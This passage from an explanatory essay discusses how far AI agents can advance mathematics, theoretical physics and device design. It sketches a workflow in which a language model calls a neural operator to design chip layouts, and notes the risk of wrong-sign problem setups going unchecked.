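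Mathematics supports Anandkumar's view, because formal proofs are easy to check and progress has been very fast. In her essay, published earlier in 2026, she noted that physics-informed networks had helped with the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem but that people had done the symbolic analysis. She asked whether AI could do both. Chandra and colleagues list the problem among those that AI agents have since solved, citing OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a solution can become infinite in finite time.

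Theoretical physics fits her view less well. Its calculations don't need a laboratory either, yet agents had made no notable breakthrough there by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues point to how hard it is to choose the right question and turn it into a calculation. *PHYRD* (2026) adds that a matching number does not prove an argument valid, and that models still skip steps and make errors in theoretical structure.

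Her case is stronger for devices such as the catheter. But simulation can replace experiments only where the equations and material properties are well known. If the open question is how a new material behaves, bad ideas can do as well in simulation as good ones, and laboratory testing remains the bottleneck.

### A language model with a physics model as a tool

A chip designer would not have to choose between the two. A language model could use a neural operator as a tool, in the same way that it already runs programs. If the designer asked for a layout that stays below 85 °C, the work could go as follows:

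1. The language model turns the request into a map of heat sources and materials, and asks about anything missing.
2. The neural operator predicts the temperature field and the derivatives of the peak temperature with respect to the layout.
3. An ordinary program reduces the field to a short report, such as the five hottest spots and the time at which each one peaks.
4. The language model reads the report, proposes a change and repeats the process.
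5. A solver checks the final design.

The third step is necessary at large scales because five trillion values would fill a language model's context about five million times. It also creates a risk, because the language model can use only what the report includes.

Several research systems already combine parts of this process. *OpenPINN/PINO* lists PDE-Agent, in which several agents call a chain of tools to solve an equation, and OpInf-LLM, which combines a language model with an operator-learning method. In *AutoNumerics* (2026), one agent turns a plain-language description into equations and boundary conditions, another proposes numerical methods, and the system uses the residual to check the results when no exact solution is available. Accelerated Understanding has not published results from combining its own model with a language model in this way.

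A residual check would not catch a mistake in the first step. Linghu and Wang found a wrong sign in ten of their own problems. When they tested one of these without giving the agents the intended solution, the programs solved the equation as written and returned the negative of the intended answer. A neural operator given a wrong input would likewise make a prediction for the wrong problem, and that prediction could look just as convincing. The designer therefore has to check the equation, materials and boundary conditions that the language model chose, as well as the predicted temperatures.
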